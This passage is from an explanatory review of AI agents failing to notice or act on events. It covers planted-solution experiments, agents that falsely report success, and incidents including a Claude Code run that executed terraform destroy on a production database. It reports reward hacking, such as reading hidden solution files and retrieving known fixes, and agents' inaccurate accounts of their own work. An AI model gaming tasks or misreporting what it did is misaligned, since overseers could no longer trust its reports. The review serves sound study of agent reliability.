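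Delay is also missing. When Froger and colleagues stopped Gaia2's clock while the models were generating text, GPT-5's score in the Time group rose from zero to 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. GPT-5 could evidently work out many of the right actions, but too late. One could redefine the last step as responding properly before a deadline, but then the result would depend on the deadline. In SentinelBench, GPT-5.4 typically took 40 to 50 seconds to finish a task after the event, which is fast enough for a job application but far too slow to stop a payment that is about to go through.

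Some mistakes do more harm than others. As Zeng and colleagues point out, an agent that ignores an important result leaves behind work that its own evidence no longer supports, while one that rebuilds too much discards verified work and may repeat side effects. Suppose that mishandling any of 99 events wastes a minute of someone's time, and mishandling the hundredth wipes a customer database. An agent that fails only on the hundredth has a success rate of 0.99 but is still a bad choice. To compare agents, one would have to multiply the probability of each mistake, including false alarms, by the harm it does and add up the results.

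### Endsley's three stages

In *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995), Mica Endsley, an engineer who studied pilots, set out an older human-factors account of noticing and understanding events. Endsley's model divides situation awareness into three stages. Perception is picking up the relevant elements of the environment, comprehension is understanding what they mean for one's goals, and projection is anticipating what they will do next.

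A driver who sees a ball roll into the street has perceived it. Realizing that somebody is probably playing nearby is comprehension, and expecting a child to run after the ball is projection. In the repair, the agent perceives the error message, comprehends that it has no test results, and projects that all later steps that need the package will also fail.

Perception and comprehension roughly match noticing and classifying in the four steps. Showing the event comes before perception. Endsley treats decisions and actions as separate from situation awareness, so a person can understand a situation fully and still act badly. Projection has no step of its own in the calculation, but an agent needs it to choose how long to sleep before checking a page again, because the right interval depends on when the page is likely to change.

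In AI safety, the nearly identical term "situational awareness" usually refers instead to a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, for instance that it is a language model, or whether it is being tested or is in real use. A system can have one kind of awareness without the other. An agent might correctly infer that it is in a test and still overlook a failed command, and a driverless car can track every pedestrian at a junction without any representation of what kind of system it is. The conference slides for *Gaia2* list "situational awareness" next to temporal reasoning among the things that older benchmarks fail to test. Given what Gaia2 measures, the term there presumably means awareness of the environment, as in Endsley's model.

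## Noticing unexpected information without acting on it

A software agent can list the files in a folder, receive a list that includes the answer to its task, and continue without using the answer. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, measured how often this happens by placing complete solutions where agents would come across them. They counted separately how often the agents saw a solution and how often they used it.

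### The planted solutions

The researchers adapted three existing benchmarks. Terminal-Bench has 80 tasks that agents perform with typed commands, such as processing data or administering a system. SWE-Bench Verified consists of real software issues that agents resolve by editing a program's code. In AppWorld, agents handle everyday tasks, such as managing email and calendars, in simulated apps. For the first two, the researchers put the solution in a file named "solution.sh" in the agent's working folder. For AppWorld, they added a command to the help page, with a note that it "returns the complete solution to this task".

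They call the ability they wanted to test *environmental curiosity*, meaning that an agent recognizes and investigates unexpected but relevant observations.

Each agent attempted each task ten times. *discovery@k* is the probability that in at least one of k attempts, the agent's commands bring the planted solution into its context. *interaction@k* is the probability that in at least one of k attempts, the agent issues a command that refers to the solution, for instance to open or run the file. If c of n attempts at a task count as successes, the estimate for both is:

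1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the chance that k randomly chosen attempts all fail. The final score is the average over all tasks. If an agent opens the solution in three of ten attempts, its interaction@1 is 0.3 and its interaction@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. Interaction@1 is the relevant figure for someone who runs the agent once.

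The table shows results for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at high reasoning effort, GLM-4.7, and a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning that the researchers had fine-tuned on terminal tasks. The last column is interaction@1 divided by discovery@1.

| Benchmark | Model | discovery@1 | interaction@1 | Used when discovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | gpt-oss-120b | 81.2% | 37.1% | 46% |
| Terminal-Bench | GLM-4.7 | 78.6% | 49.9% | 63% |
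| Terminal-Bench | Command A Reasoning | 79.7% | 50.3% | 63% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | gpt-oss-120b | 98.2% | 17.4% | 18% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | GLM-4.7 | 53.4% | 5.9% | 11% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Command A Reasoning | 93.9% | 14.8% | 16% |
| AppWorld | gpt-oss-120b | 97.5% | 0.5% | under 1% |
| AppWorld | GLM-4.7 | 100.0% | 0.3% | under 1% |
| AppWorld | Command A Reasoning | 90.8% | 6.3% | 7% |

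Engländer and colleagues conclude that in most trials, agents ignore the solutions they discover. This is true for AppWorld and SWE-Bench, but on Terminal-Bench two of the three models used most of the solutions they found.

The agents' instructions also affect how to interpret these figures. The AppWorld prompt required agents to open the help page first, so discovery there was nearly automatic. The Terminal-Bench prompt instructed agents to investigate every file they discovered before starting the task, so an agent that left solution.sh unopened was also disobeying an instruction.

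### Tools, reasoning effort, prompts and training

Agents used the solution less often when they had an additional tool. On SWE-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used it in 17.4% of attempts when it had only a command line, and in 11.3% when it also had a file editor. In a different harness, the rate fell from 16.0% to 8.4%. The researchers suspect that an agent with a dedicated editor starts editing right away instead of looking around first.

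More reasoning, by contrast, raised gpt-oss-120b's interaction@1 on Terminal-Bench, from 11.1% at low effort to 27.9% at medium and 37.1% at high. On AppWorld, the score stayed near zero at every setting.

Prompts helped most when they were specific. With the basic Terminal-Bench prompt, gpt-oss-120b used the planted solution in 23.1% of attempts. An instruction to explore raised this to 29.3%, and adding "Be curious" raised it only to 30.1%. The instruction to investigate every file, which the main experiments used, raised it to 37.1%. That instruction also raised the success rate on the original benchmark, without planted solutions, from 40.0% to 44.5%. According to Engländer and colleagues, the configurations that maximize curiosity also perform best on the original benchmarks. This is true of the prompts, but the file editor improved performance while reducing curiosity.

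The evidence on fine-tuning is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The paper compares a model trained on AppWorld tasks with one trained on a broader range of terminal tasks. On AppWorld, the narrowly trained model solved more tasks per attempt (44.2% against 34.5%) but used the planted solution less often (3.7% against 6.3%). It also used the solution less often on Terminal-Bench (40.8% against 50.3%), but mainly because it discovered fewer solutions. When they did discover one, both models used it about 63% of the time. On SWE-Bench, a model trained on software engineering tasks used the planted solution more often than the model trained on terminal tasks (21.5% against 14.8%). Three attempts to train agents directly to use unexpected information brought no improvement.

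### Whether the agents were avoiding a trap or a cheat

An agent might have good reasons to leave a file called solution.sh alone, since the file could be a trap or using it could be cheating. To check for such reasons, Engländer and colleagues had GLM-4.7 classify the runs in which the agent did not use the solution, based on the agent's reasoning in the three turns after each discovery. No agent was found to have suspected a trap. For every model and benchmark, the agent's reasoning included a preference for its own approach in at most 4.9% of these runs. In nearly all the others, the agent either never mentioned the solution or mentioned it and moved on. In one AppWorld run, gpt-oss-120b listed "solution" among the available apps, between "simple_note" and "splitwise", and then went on to the phone app.

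The sorting had no category for agents that declined because they saw using the solution as cheating. Such agents would probably have ended up under "prefers own approach", which was rare, but models don't always write down their reasons. The researchers also tried renaming the file README.md. If the word "solution" had put agents off, they should have opened the renamed file more often, but they opened it in 37.5% of attempts, practically the same as before.

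Interaction@1 for gpt-oss-120b rose from 37.1% to 53.3% when the agent was asked, at the moment of discovery, to reflect on whether anything it had observed was relevant. It rose to 95.0% when the agent was told to run the file. The larger increase shows that the agent could use the solution, but the explicit instruction also removed any doubt about permission. The request to reflect didn't grant permission, so the smaller increase is better evidence of why the agent often didn't use the file. The main problem for these models was probably that they didn't recognize the file's relevance.

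That may not be true of other models. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) hid solution files in text-based games and counted reading one as reward hacking, which means exploiting a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. The share of runs in which a model read the file ranged from 0% for GPT-5.4 to 56% for Grok 4.1 Fast, with gpt-oss-120b at 11%. Lower scores are better on this test, unlike on the one by Engländer and colleagues. In further tests with five models, which could also exploit a bug in the game, cheating generally became more common as the games got harder and less common when the prompt forbade it, so those models were evidently making something like a choice. But Roth and colleagues do not report how often a model saw the file and left it closed, so GPT-5.4 may have scored 0% because it held back or because it never looked.

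### Newer models

Engländer and colleagues tested none of the strongest models of late 2026. The closest evidence on newer models comes from Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark built from software problems that developers have already solved. In 63% of its successful runs, the model retrieved the known fix, mostly from the public web, instead of working it out. When Cursor blocked web access and removed the project's history, the success rate of Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The older Opus 4.6's rate changed by less than one percentage point.

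These agents mostly went looking for an answer, whereas the planted solutions appeared without the agents searching for them. In one run, though, an agent began searching after it unexpectedly failed to reproduce a bug with the copy of a program installed on its computer. It inferred that someone had already fixed the bug and looked for the fix. The planted solutions were meant to prompt this kind of inference, so the low interaction rates of the older models may no longer be typical.

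### Warnings and contradictions

An agent that ignores a planted solution can still complete the task, but ignoring a warning can do harm, so agents might treat warnings differently.

*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) tested this with single prompts instead of agent runs. Each of 64 written radiology scenarios described a lung nodule and a dangerous second finding, such as a collapsed lung. When asked for all significant findings, the models reported the second one practically every time, which shows that they could recognize the danger. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, four models reported it in only 8% to 53% of cases. In a smaller test of flagship models, GPT-5 never reported it in its valid responses to the narrower request, though only nine cases allowed a comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported it in at most 9% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.8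 in at least 83%.

Whether an agent reports what it notices may also depend on whether it has been told to report. In *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?* (2026), four AI systems came across harmful messages in plain text. Without a reporting policy, three of the four never notified another agent in 32 sessions each. With a policy, all four notified another agent in at least 31 of 32 sessions.

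Agents can also recognize a conflict and still act on the wrong information. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested coding agents on projects whose instruction files no longer matched the code. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs, yet 86.2% of its choices in those runs followed the outdated file. Codex CLI followed the file even more often and mentioned the conflict in only two of 80 replies. Claude Code's report counts as a partial response because users could then correct the result.

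*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested agents by giving them corrupted tool results. When two Qwen models adopted the corrupted output of a code-running tool, their reasoning mentioned a conflict at least 88% of the time. But across all models and both tools tested, only 4.2% of the final answers that relied on corrupted content warned the user.

Contradictory evidence also comes up without anyone planting it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude annotate 95 failed runs from older public logs of multi-agent systems. In 68 of them, something contradicted the error before the run failed. The agents acted on it in seven runs, acknowledged it without acting in 19 and never mentioned it in 41. In one run, an agent checking the results noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.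 The sample leaves out runs in which agents used such evidence and succeeded, so it can't show how often agents ignore contradictions in general.

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) also included successful runs. Across more than 25,000 runs with three models, it found that agents gathered a result and then proceeded without taking it into account in 68% of the reasoning records. The rate was higher for routine workflows (82%) than for tasks that required testing hypotheses (60%). Some of this may be harmless, since many results in a routine workflow don't require a change of plan.

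Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, come closest to showing where agents go wrong in using evidence. Their agents experimented on simulated gene networks to find a hidden fault. In sessions where several faults could explain the symptoms but experiments could tell them apart, agents ran at least one of those experiments 91% of the time. They named the right fault in only 30% of the sessions where they ran one.

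The researchers then gave seven models complete records of earlier investigations. When the record listed two possible faults and what each predicted for every experiment, the models chose the correct one 88% to 100% of the time. When they had to work out the predictions themselves, accuracy fell to between 51% and 74%. They could find the decisive result in a long record but often could not tell what it implied. Prompting them to look more carefully would probably help less with this problem than with overlooking a file whose name makes its purpose clear.

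### The argument that agents sample without investigating

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) argues that current agents explore "stochastically" rather than curiously. A model's weights stay fixed while it works, so the function that turns text into predictions stays the same. New observations change only the text the model receives, and settings such as temperature change only how randomly it chooses among possible continuations. The paper argues that memory and search methods also change only the input or the sampling.

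Their definition of curiosity comes from research on reinforcement learning, in which systems learn from rewards. It has four requirements, each with a proposed test of behavior:

| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| The agent predicts how its environment will respond to its actions | Compare its predictions with what happens |
| Its predictions improve through what it observes during the task | Check that its errors fall more than those of an agent without the observations |
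| It chooses actions partly for what it expects to learn from them | Offer equally useful actions and see whether it prefers the more informative one, and whether the preference disappears without the internal signal that rewards learning |
| The improvement outlasts the context window | Clear the context and see whether the improvement survives only if the agent keeps its stored state |

A fifth requirement, that the agent choose its own questions, applies only to open-ended research. When investigating a new material, for example, a stochastic explorer generates many hypotheses and tests them in arbitrary order, while a curious one predicts each experiment's result under each hypothesis and runs the experiment that best distinguishes between the hypotheses.

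One objection is that a fixed function can still learn from its input, as language models do when they pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this could meet the first two requirements. They reply that nothing leads such a model to choose actions for the information they would provide, and that the learning is lost when the examples leave the context window. But they also credit the WorldLLM system with meeting all four requirements, and it stores its hypotheses in ordinary language without changing the model's weights, so fixed weights can't be the decisive obstacle.

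An existing agent that passed all four tests would be strong evidence against their position. They also concede that if a system's relevant computation is hidden inside the model, we can conclude only that nobody has shown it to be curious. That probably applies to many commercial agents, so their own standard doesn't support the general claim that current agents do not explore curiously.

Work by Engländer and colleagues has been cited as evidence that tool-using agents do not measurably improve their predictions from what they observe, but the planted-solution experiment did not measure predictions. An agent that ran every solution.sh it found would have a perfect interaction score without meeting any of the four requirements. The gene-network experiments are better evidence. In these, agents chose experiments that could distinguish the true fault from an alternative 24.1% of the time,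 compared with 19.2% for random choices. This suggests that the agents only weakly preferred informative actions, although the researchers identified the informative experiments using knowledge the agents did not have.

### What a detection score measures

The result of a detection test depends heavily on what counts as detection. In 100 typical Terminal-Bench attempts by gpt-oss-120b, the planted solution appeared in the context in about 81, and the agent used it in 37 of those. In the other 44, the agent never mentioned the solution in 22, mentioned it without planning to use it in 20, and preferred its own approach in two. The detection rate is therefore about 81% if the solution only has to appear in the context, but about 59% if the agent has to mention or use it. Discovery@1 covers only the first step of the four-step chain from the previous section, in which the harness shows the event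 to the model.

A low discovery score means the agent often had no chance to respond knowingly, because the unexpected information never reached its context. A high score shows only that the information got there, and the agent may have missed it or noticed it without acting. Treating discovery as proof of noticing would be like crediting a car with detecting every pedestrian who appeared in its camera images. On AppWorld, for example, GLM-4.7 had 100% discovery and 0.3% interaction.

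A test of detection and response would also have to record what the agent did next and compare it with the proper response, which might be to use the information, report it or leave it alone. Asking the same model an open question about the same material, as Shin did, would help distinguish an agent that can't recognize a hazard from one that recognizes it only when asked.

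## Wrong beliefs about the state of a screen, page or file system

The agents that ignored a planted solution mostly had accurate information and didn't use it. In other failures, the agent has wrong information. It proceeds as if a nonexistent folder exists, or as if a website has accepted an order that the site lost. *Misperceived state* is a difference between an agent's environment and what the agent takes to be true of it. Observers can infer what the agent takes to be true from its messages and next action. For example, an agent that moves files into a folder is treating the folder as real.

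### Where the wrong belief comes from

An agent buying a concert ticket online for a user who will pay up to $600 could go wrong in at least five ways.

An agent may misread a screenshot. The harness sends the model a picture of the page, the model locates the "Buy" button and returns coordinates, and the harness clicks there. If the coordinates are slightly off, or the button is grayed out, nothing happens. The agent then has to work out whether the click had any effect from a new screenshot that looks almost the same as the last one.

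An observation can also be accurate at first and then go stale. The agent reads a price of $500, spends ten steps comparing seats, and then relies on the $500 still in its context. Nothing in the context marks the figure as old, but rereading the page would give the current price.

Someone or something may also change the environment between the agent's last check and its action. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes it for agents that call tools: one call reads the state of a calendar, say, a later call assumes that state, and another person or program alters it in between. Browser agents are exposed to such changes because the model may take several seconds to choose an action while the page keeps running. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, write the condition for such an error as:

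s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

s_c is the state of the page at the check, s_u is its state when the agent acts, and Bind(a, s) is the element or value that the action a refers to in state s. If an advertisement slides into the place of the "Buy" button, the same click refers to a different element. If the price refreshes to $700, the click still lands on the button but buys at a price the user ruled out. The formula fits expired login codes less well, because the agent types the same code into the same field and only the code's validity has changed. Checking again shortens the time between check and action but can't eliminate it, so the page may still change before the agent acts.

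A silent failure is a failed or wrong operation that produces no error message. For example, a page may show "Order confirmed" when the server never recorded the order. Some failures are silent only to some programs. A bug report on *Obsidian CLI*, the command-line version of a note-taking program, describes a command for moving notes that prints an error when the destination folder doesn't exist but still returns the exit code for success. A script that checks only the exit code would miss this failure, though an agent that reads the text can notice it.

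In an assumed success, the agent wrongly infers that an operation achieved its purpose, though the operation itself may have worked as designed. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000, then told the user to search again to see all the serious findings. But the website's own search requests still specified a limit of 100, which overrode the new default. A single search through the website would have revealed the mistake.

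Silent failures and assumed successes often occur together, because a silent failure misleads only an agent that takes the lack of an error message as proof of success. Agents also overlook error messages in long outputs and sometimes mistake a real system for a simulated one, but those mistakes have different causes.

### A lost folder

In July 2025 Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, lost files belonging to the product manager Anuraag Gupta. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* summarizes Gupta's account. Gupta had asked the agent to move the contents of a folder into a new folder called "anuraag_xyz project". The agent issued a command to create the folder, treated the command as successful, and issued commands to move the files there. Afterwards it could find neither the folder nor the files.

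Gupta says the new folder never existed, so Windows treated its name as a file name and gave that name to each file in turn, with each one overwriting the last. Commenters on Hacker News, in a thread that the site frontpage reproduces, dispute this. One says that Windows will not move several files to a single missing destination. Another points out that the final file should have survived under the new name, but the agent's listing doesn't show it. The commenters also disagree among themselves about what Windows does here, so the cause remains unsettled.

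On either account, the agent didn't check that the folder existed before it moved the files. Listing the parent folder between the two commands would have shown whether the folder was there, and would have taken one tool call and probably a few seconds. Moving a single file first and then looking for it would also have protected against the other possible causes, while risking only that file.

In *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*, a user of the code editor Cursor reports overwriting of the kind Gupta describes. An agent renamed hundreds of images with a loop written for a different command shell. The part of each name that should have varied came out empty, so about 883 files were given the same name and only one remained.

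### A deleted database

The cause is clearer in a loss from February 2026 that Alexey Grigorev describes step by step in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. Grigorev was using Claude Code and Terraform to move a website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. Terraform creates and deletes cloud resources, and it records the ones it manages in a "state file". The same Terraform setup managed an online course platform with two and a half years of student work.

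1. Grigorev had a new computer, and the state file was still on the old one. Terraform found no record of any resources and began to create everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list and stopped it, but some duplicates already existed.
2. Grigorev told the agent to identify the duplicates with AWS's own command-line tool and delete only those.
3. Meanwhile, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison.
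4. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the real course platform. Grigorev didn't notice.
5. The agent ran into trouble with the deletion and announced that it would use the command "terraform destroy" instead, since Terraform had created the duplicates. This seemed logical to Grigorev, who let it continue.
6. Terraform deleted the course platform, including its database and the automatic backups.

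At step 5, both the agent and Grigorev believed the state file described the duplicates. Terraform normally lists what it is about to delete and waits for confirmation. Grigorev's timeline mentions an "auto-approve" command, which skips that confirmation. The list would have included the production database, and Grigorev had already recognized one suspicious list at step 1.

Whether a check is worth its cost depends on four quantities. Let p be the probability that the action rests on a wrong belief, d the probability that the check reveals it, L the loss it would prevent and c the cost of the check. The check pays if:

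p × d × L > c

The course platform was offline for about 24 hours, or 1,440 minutes. Assuming that reading the list takes one minute and that this minute counts the same as a minute offline, the check is worthwhile if it prevents such an outage more than once in 1,440 uses. The loss could also have been permanent. AWS support happened to find a backup that Grigorev couldn't see, and the faster support plan added about 10% to the cloud bill. For an action that is easy to undo, such as creating an empty folder, the loss L is so small that the same check may not be worth a minute.

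Grigorev now reviews every Terraform plan and runs the commands personally. That is safer but gives up much of the convenience of an agent. According to Fortune (2026), users can set Claude Code to require permission before certain actions, but some coders prefer to let it decide more for itself, partly to save time.

### How often agents finish without having succeeded

*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested browser agents on 519 tasks across seven self-hosted websites. Each agent attempted every task twice, once on the normal website and once with a disturbance that a competent user could detect and work around, such as a slow response, a decoy entry or a false "Saved" message. The researchers scored each run by what the website's server had recorded at the end, regardless of the agent's closing message.

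The table shows the results for six agents that received the page's structure as text. The last column covers the disturbed runs that the agent declared finished.

| Model | Passed, normal site | Passed, disturbed site | Failed despite being declared finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% | 44.5% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.2% | 42.6% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.3% | 35.1% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.5% | 31.6% | 55% |
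| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.3% | 28.1% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 33.1% | 15.2% | 85% |

People coped better. On a subset of 140 tasks, their pass rate fell from 76.4% to 66.4% on the first attempt.

The most damaging disturbance was a forged success message. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a success message, and ended the run at step 5 without checking the order's status. The server had not recorded the return. Across the six agents, 70% of runs with forged success messages failed. To pass, an agent had to read the relevant page again and find another way to make the change.

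Yin and colleagues classify 75% of these agents' failures as "belief failures", but they infer the belief from behavior. A run counts if the agent ends it with the "done" action while a required change is missing, even if the agent openly admits that it gave up. A narrower category requires a word such as "saved" or "sent" in the agent's final reasoning, but a keyword search for "sent" would also match "not sent". The figures in the last column are therefore an upper limit on false claims, under conditions that the researchers designed to be difficult. The models are also no longer the newest, since Claude Opus 4.7 dates from April 2026.

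*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations from a public leaderboard, in which eight somewhat older models worked under ordinary conditions. In 1,730 of them, the database didn't end up in the required state. In 616 of those failures, or 36%, the agent's last message said that an action, such as a refund, had been completed. The share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to argue in its written reasoning that the action must have worked instead of checking. Advani assigned the labels by searching for set phrases, and a manual review of 200 conversations agreed with 91.5% of the labels.

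These percentages are shares of failures, but a user who reads "your refund is on its way" would want to know how often such messages are false. If every successful conversation also ended with a claim of success, 616 of 8,762 such claims were false, or about 7%. The rates in the browser study were much higher, but its tasks were different and its websites were often actively misleading.

Feedback from the environment appears to matter a great deal. In Advani's data, false claims made up nearly half of the failures in airline and retail conversations but only 3% in telecom support, where the simulated customer could check the state of the phone. The low figure rests on 15 false claims in a single domain, so something else about telecom support might explain it. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) offers a similar explanation for a contrast between two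 fields. Software engineering agents overlooked their errors in 76% of cases but still solved 72% of tasks, because failing tests exposed the errors. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of tasks, because their environment rarely confirmed whether a correction had worked.

Tests can also pass while the agent is wrong about something they don't cover. In one case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, an agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported that it was done. But it had uploaded them to a new branch of the main project, while the request it was supposed to update used a branch in the contributor's own copy. Of the unfaithful claims in that study, 235 (69.3%) overstated the success of the task, including 110 that exaggerated how complete the work was. These figures cover only unfaithful claims, so they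 don't show how often coding agents make them.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) draws on failures that users reported. Agents misreported their own actions in 10.3% of cases and the state of the local environment in 3.2%. Users can report only the false statements they discover, so the true rates may be higher. One user later found that an agent had left unchanged one of 15 files it had reported changing.

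Agents also make the opposite error, failing to report that they have achieved a goal. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tested agents that act in simulated physical spaces. One model, InternVL3.5-38B, achieved its goal in 399 episodes but failed to report this in 201 of them, and mostly kept moving around instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to report success in only four episodes. Some agents also reported success before making any progress. The study's results could not show whether these agents had misjudged the situation or were using the report as a default way to stop.

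### Structured page data and checks before acting

An agent given structured page data receives a list of the page's elements, such as buttons and text fields, and can refer to an element by its identifier instead of its position. In the browser study, agents with structured data had pass rates on undisturbed tasks 21 to 51 percentage points higher than screenshot-only agents running the same models. The two groups used different harnesses, so the data format may not account for the whole difference.

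The format also changed how agents failed. Screenshot agents mostly had action failures, typically repeating the same action without progress. Agents with structured data could operate the page, and most of their failures came from stopping too early. In 18% of their failures, they made all the required changes but also changed something they should have left alone. The screenshot agents almost never got far enough to make this mistake.

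Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on pages that changed while the agent was choosing its action. All ten failed on at least one type of change. Agents that identified elements by name often withstood pop-ups and layout shifts, because the click either reached the intended button or failed. The agent Midscene, which read structured data but clicked by coordinates, was as vulnerable as the screenshot agents. None of the designs prevented errors caused by changed prices or expired codes.

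Jiang and colleagues propose a check just before the action. While the model chooses an action, code in the browser records changes to the page's elements, text and layout. If there are any changes by the time the agent is ready to act, the harness cancels the action and alerts the user. Jiang and colleagues say that this cuts the time in which a change could go unnoticed from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second and adds negligible running time. Interruptions could be a bigger drawback, because a rotating advertisement might trigger one cancellation after another even if it has nothing to do with the task. The code also monitors only the page in the browser, so it would not detect a price that has changed on the server but not yet on the screen.

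### Reading back and separate verifiers

Reading back means checking the state again after changing it, for example by opening the list of orders after placing an order. Yin and colleagues recommend it for agents with structured data. These agents end most of their failed runs themselves, so a larger step limit would help them little. Yin and colleagues did not test how much reading back helps. The benefit could be large, because in the cases with forged success messages, a second look at the page would have revealed the missing change. But the agent would still have had to fix the problem, and each read-back adds at least one step.

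The second check has to examine the actual environment. In *Antigravity bug*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity reports that the tool displayed a list of passed tests and a set of file changes. Six separate checks of the disk found none of the changes, and one of the supposed test files did not exist.

Another option is to have a second model read the record of the run and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tried this with five judge models and five sets of instructions, and measured the results by AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing yields 0.5, and no combination exceeded 0.65. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did no better when it also received the full specification of the task (0.632, against 0.640 for its best result without it). The judges tended to take a confident closing message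 as evidence of success. Some of them, including GPT-4o, are now old, so current models might do better.

A simple statistical classifier, trained on word frequencies in labeled conversations, scored about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. If it screened 1,000 conversations, 70 of which ended in a false claim, and flagged the 100 most suspicious, it would catch about 50 of the 70 and raise about 50 false alarms, based on the rates Advani reports. The best judge model would catch about nine. The classifier also takes about a millisecond per conversation, compared with four seconds for a judge.

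The classifier's AUROC fell to about 0.67 when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. In a preliminary test, rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style changed the classifier's output in roughly 20% to 25% of cases. Both methods use only what the agent wrote and received, so Advani recommends comparing the agent's claim directly with the database when the stakes are high.

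### The Tempe crash

In most of these software cases, the agent didn't look again. By contrast, the automated vehicle that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018, observed her for several seconds before hitting her. Herzberg was walking a bicycle across a street at night, outside a crosswalk. The vehicle was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported on the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

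According to the Smart Cities Dive summary of the investigation, the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It then reclassified her several times, including as "vehicle" and "other", and couldn't predict her path. The NTSB found that after each change, the system no longer used the object's earlier movements to predict where it would go. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reports that the system's design also made no allowance for pedestrians outside crosswalks. The system did not identify a bicycle moving into the vehicle's path until 1.2 seconds before the impact, which was too late to brake safely. KPBS (2019) adds that the braking system was not designed to avoid an imminent collision.

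Of the four steps from an event to a proper response, the system failed at classification. The sensor data showed Herzberg and the system detected her, but it did not classify her correctly for 4.4 seconds. More frequent sensing would not have solved this, because the system already had new measurements but failed to connect them. A software agent could fail similarly if it checked a filling disk every hour but compaction removed the earlier readings from its context. Its context would show that the disk was 90% full, but not that it had been 80% full an hour before.

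Because the system was experimental, Uber had a safety operator in the driver's seat to supervise it. The Tempe police found that the operator had been watching a television show during the drive. The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was that the operator, distracted by a cell phone, failed to monitor the road and the automated system. It also blamed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and ineffective oversight of its operators.

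Grigorev, by contrast, was following the agent's work and read the announcement before the deletion, but he shared the agent's wrong belief about the state file. The safety operator could have seen Herzberg by watching the road, whereas to notice the mistake Grigorev would have had to open the state file or have Terraform list the resources it was about to delete.

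## Warnings and errors buried in long tool outputs

Unlike Grigorev's agent, an agent may have the correction in its input and still not act on it. Suppose the agent repairing a program runs a much larger set of tests, and the command prints 5,000 lines. Line 2,300 is a notice that a package is missing and that the tests for the repaired part did not run. The output ends with a count of passed tests, and the agent reports that the repair works.

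*Salience* is how readily a piece of information stands out from its surroundings. Line 2,300 has little salience because it is in the middle of a long text, resembles the lines around it, and comes before a reassuring ending.

Agents respond to most plain tool errors. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), agents recovered after 89.8% of the tool errors in a general sample of runs. But agents that fail seem to respond much less often than agents that succeed. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,184 failed and 610 successful runs of coding agents. Error signals appeared in 72% of the failed runs and 74% of the successful ones. The agent responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs, but in only 37% of the failed runs before recovery became impossible.

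Part of that gap is inevitable, because a run that recovers from an error has usually responded to it. The models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, are also no longer current. Ignored or misread output was the root cause of only 8.5% of the failures, compared with 30.7% for unverified assumptions. An overlooked message is therefore more often a missed chance to recover than the original cause of the failure.

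### Loss before the model sees the text

A warning or error line may never reach the model. Wang, Pei and colleagues note in *Agent System Operations* (2026) that many harnesses keep only the most recent part of a long history, which may discard important early instructions.

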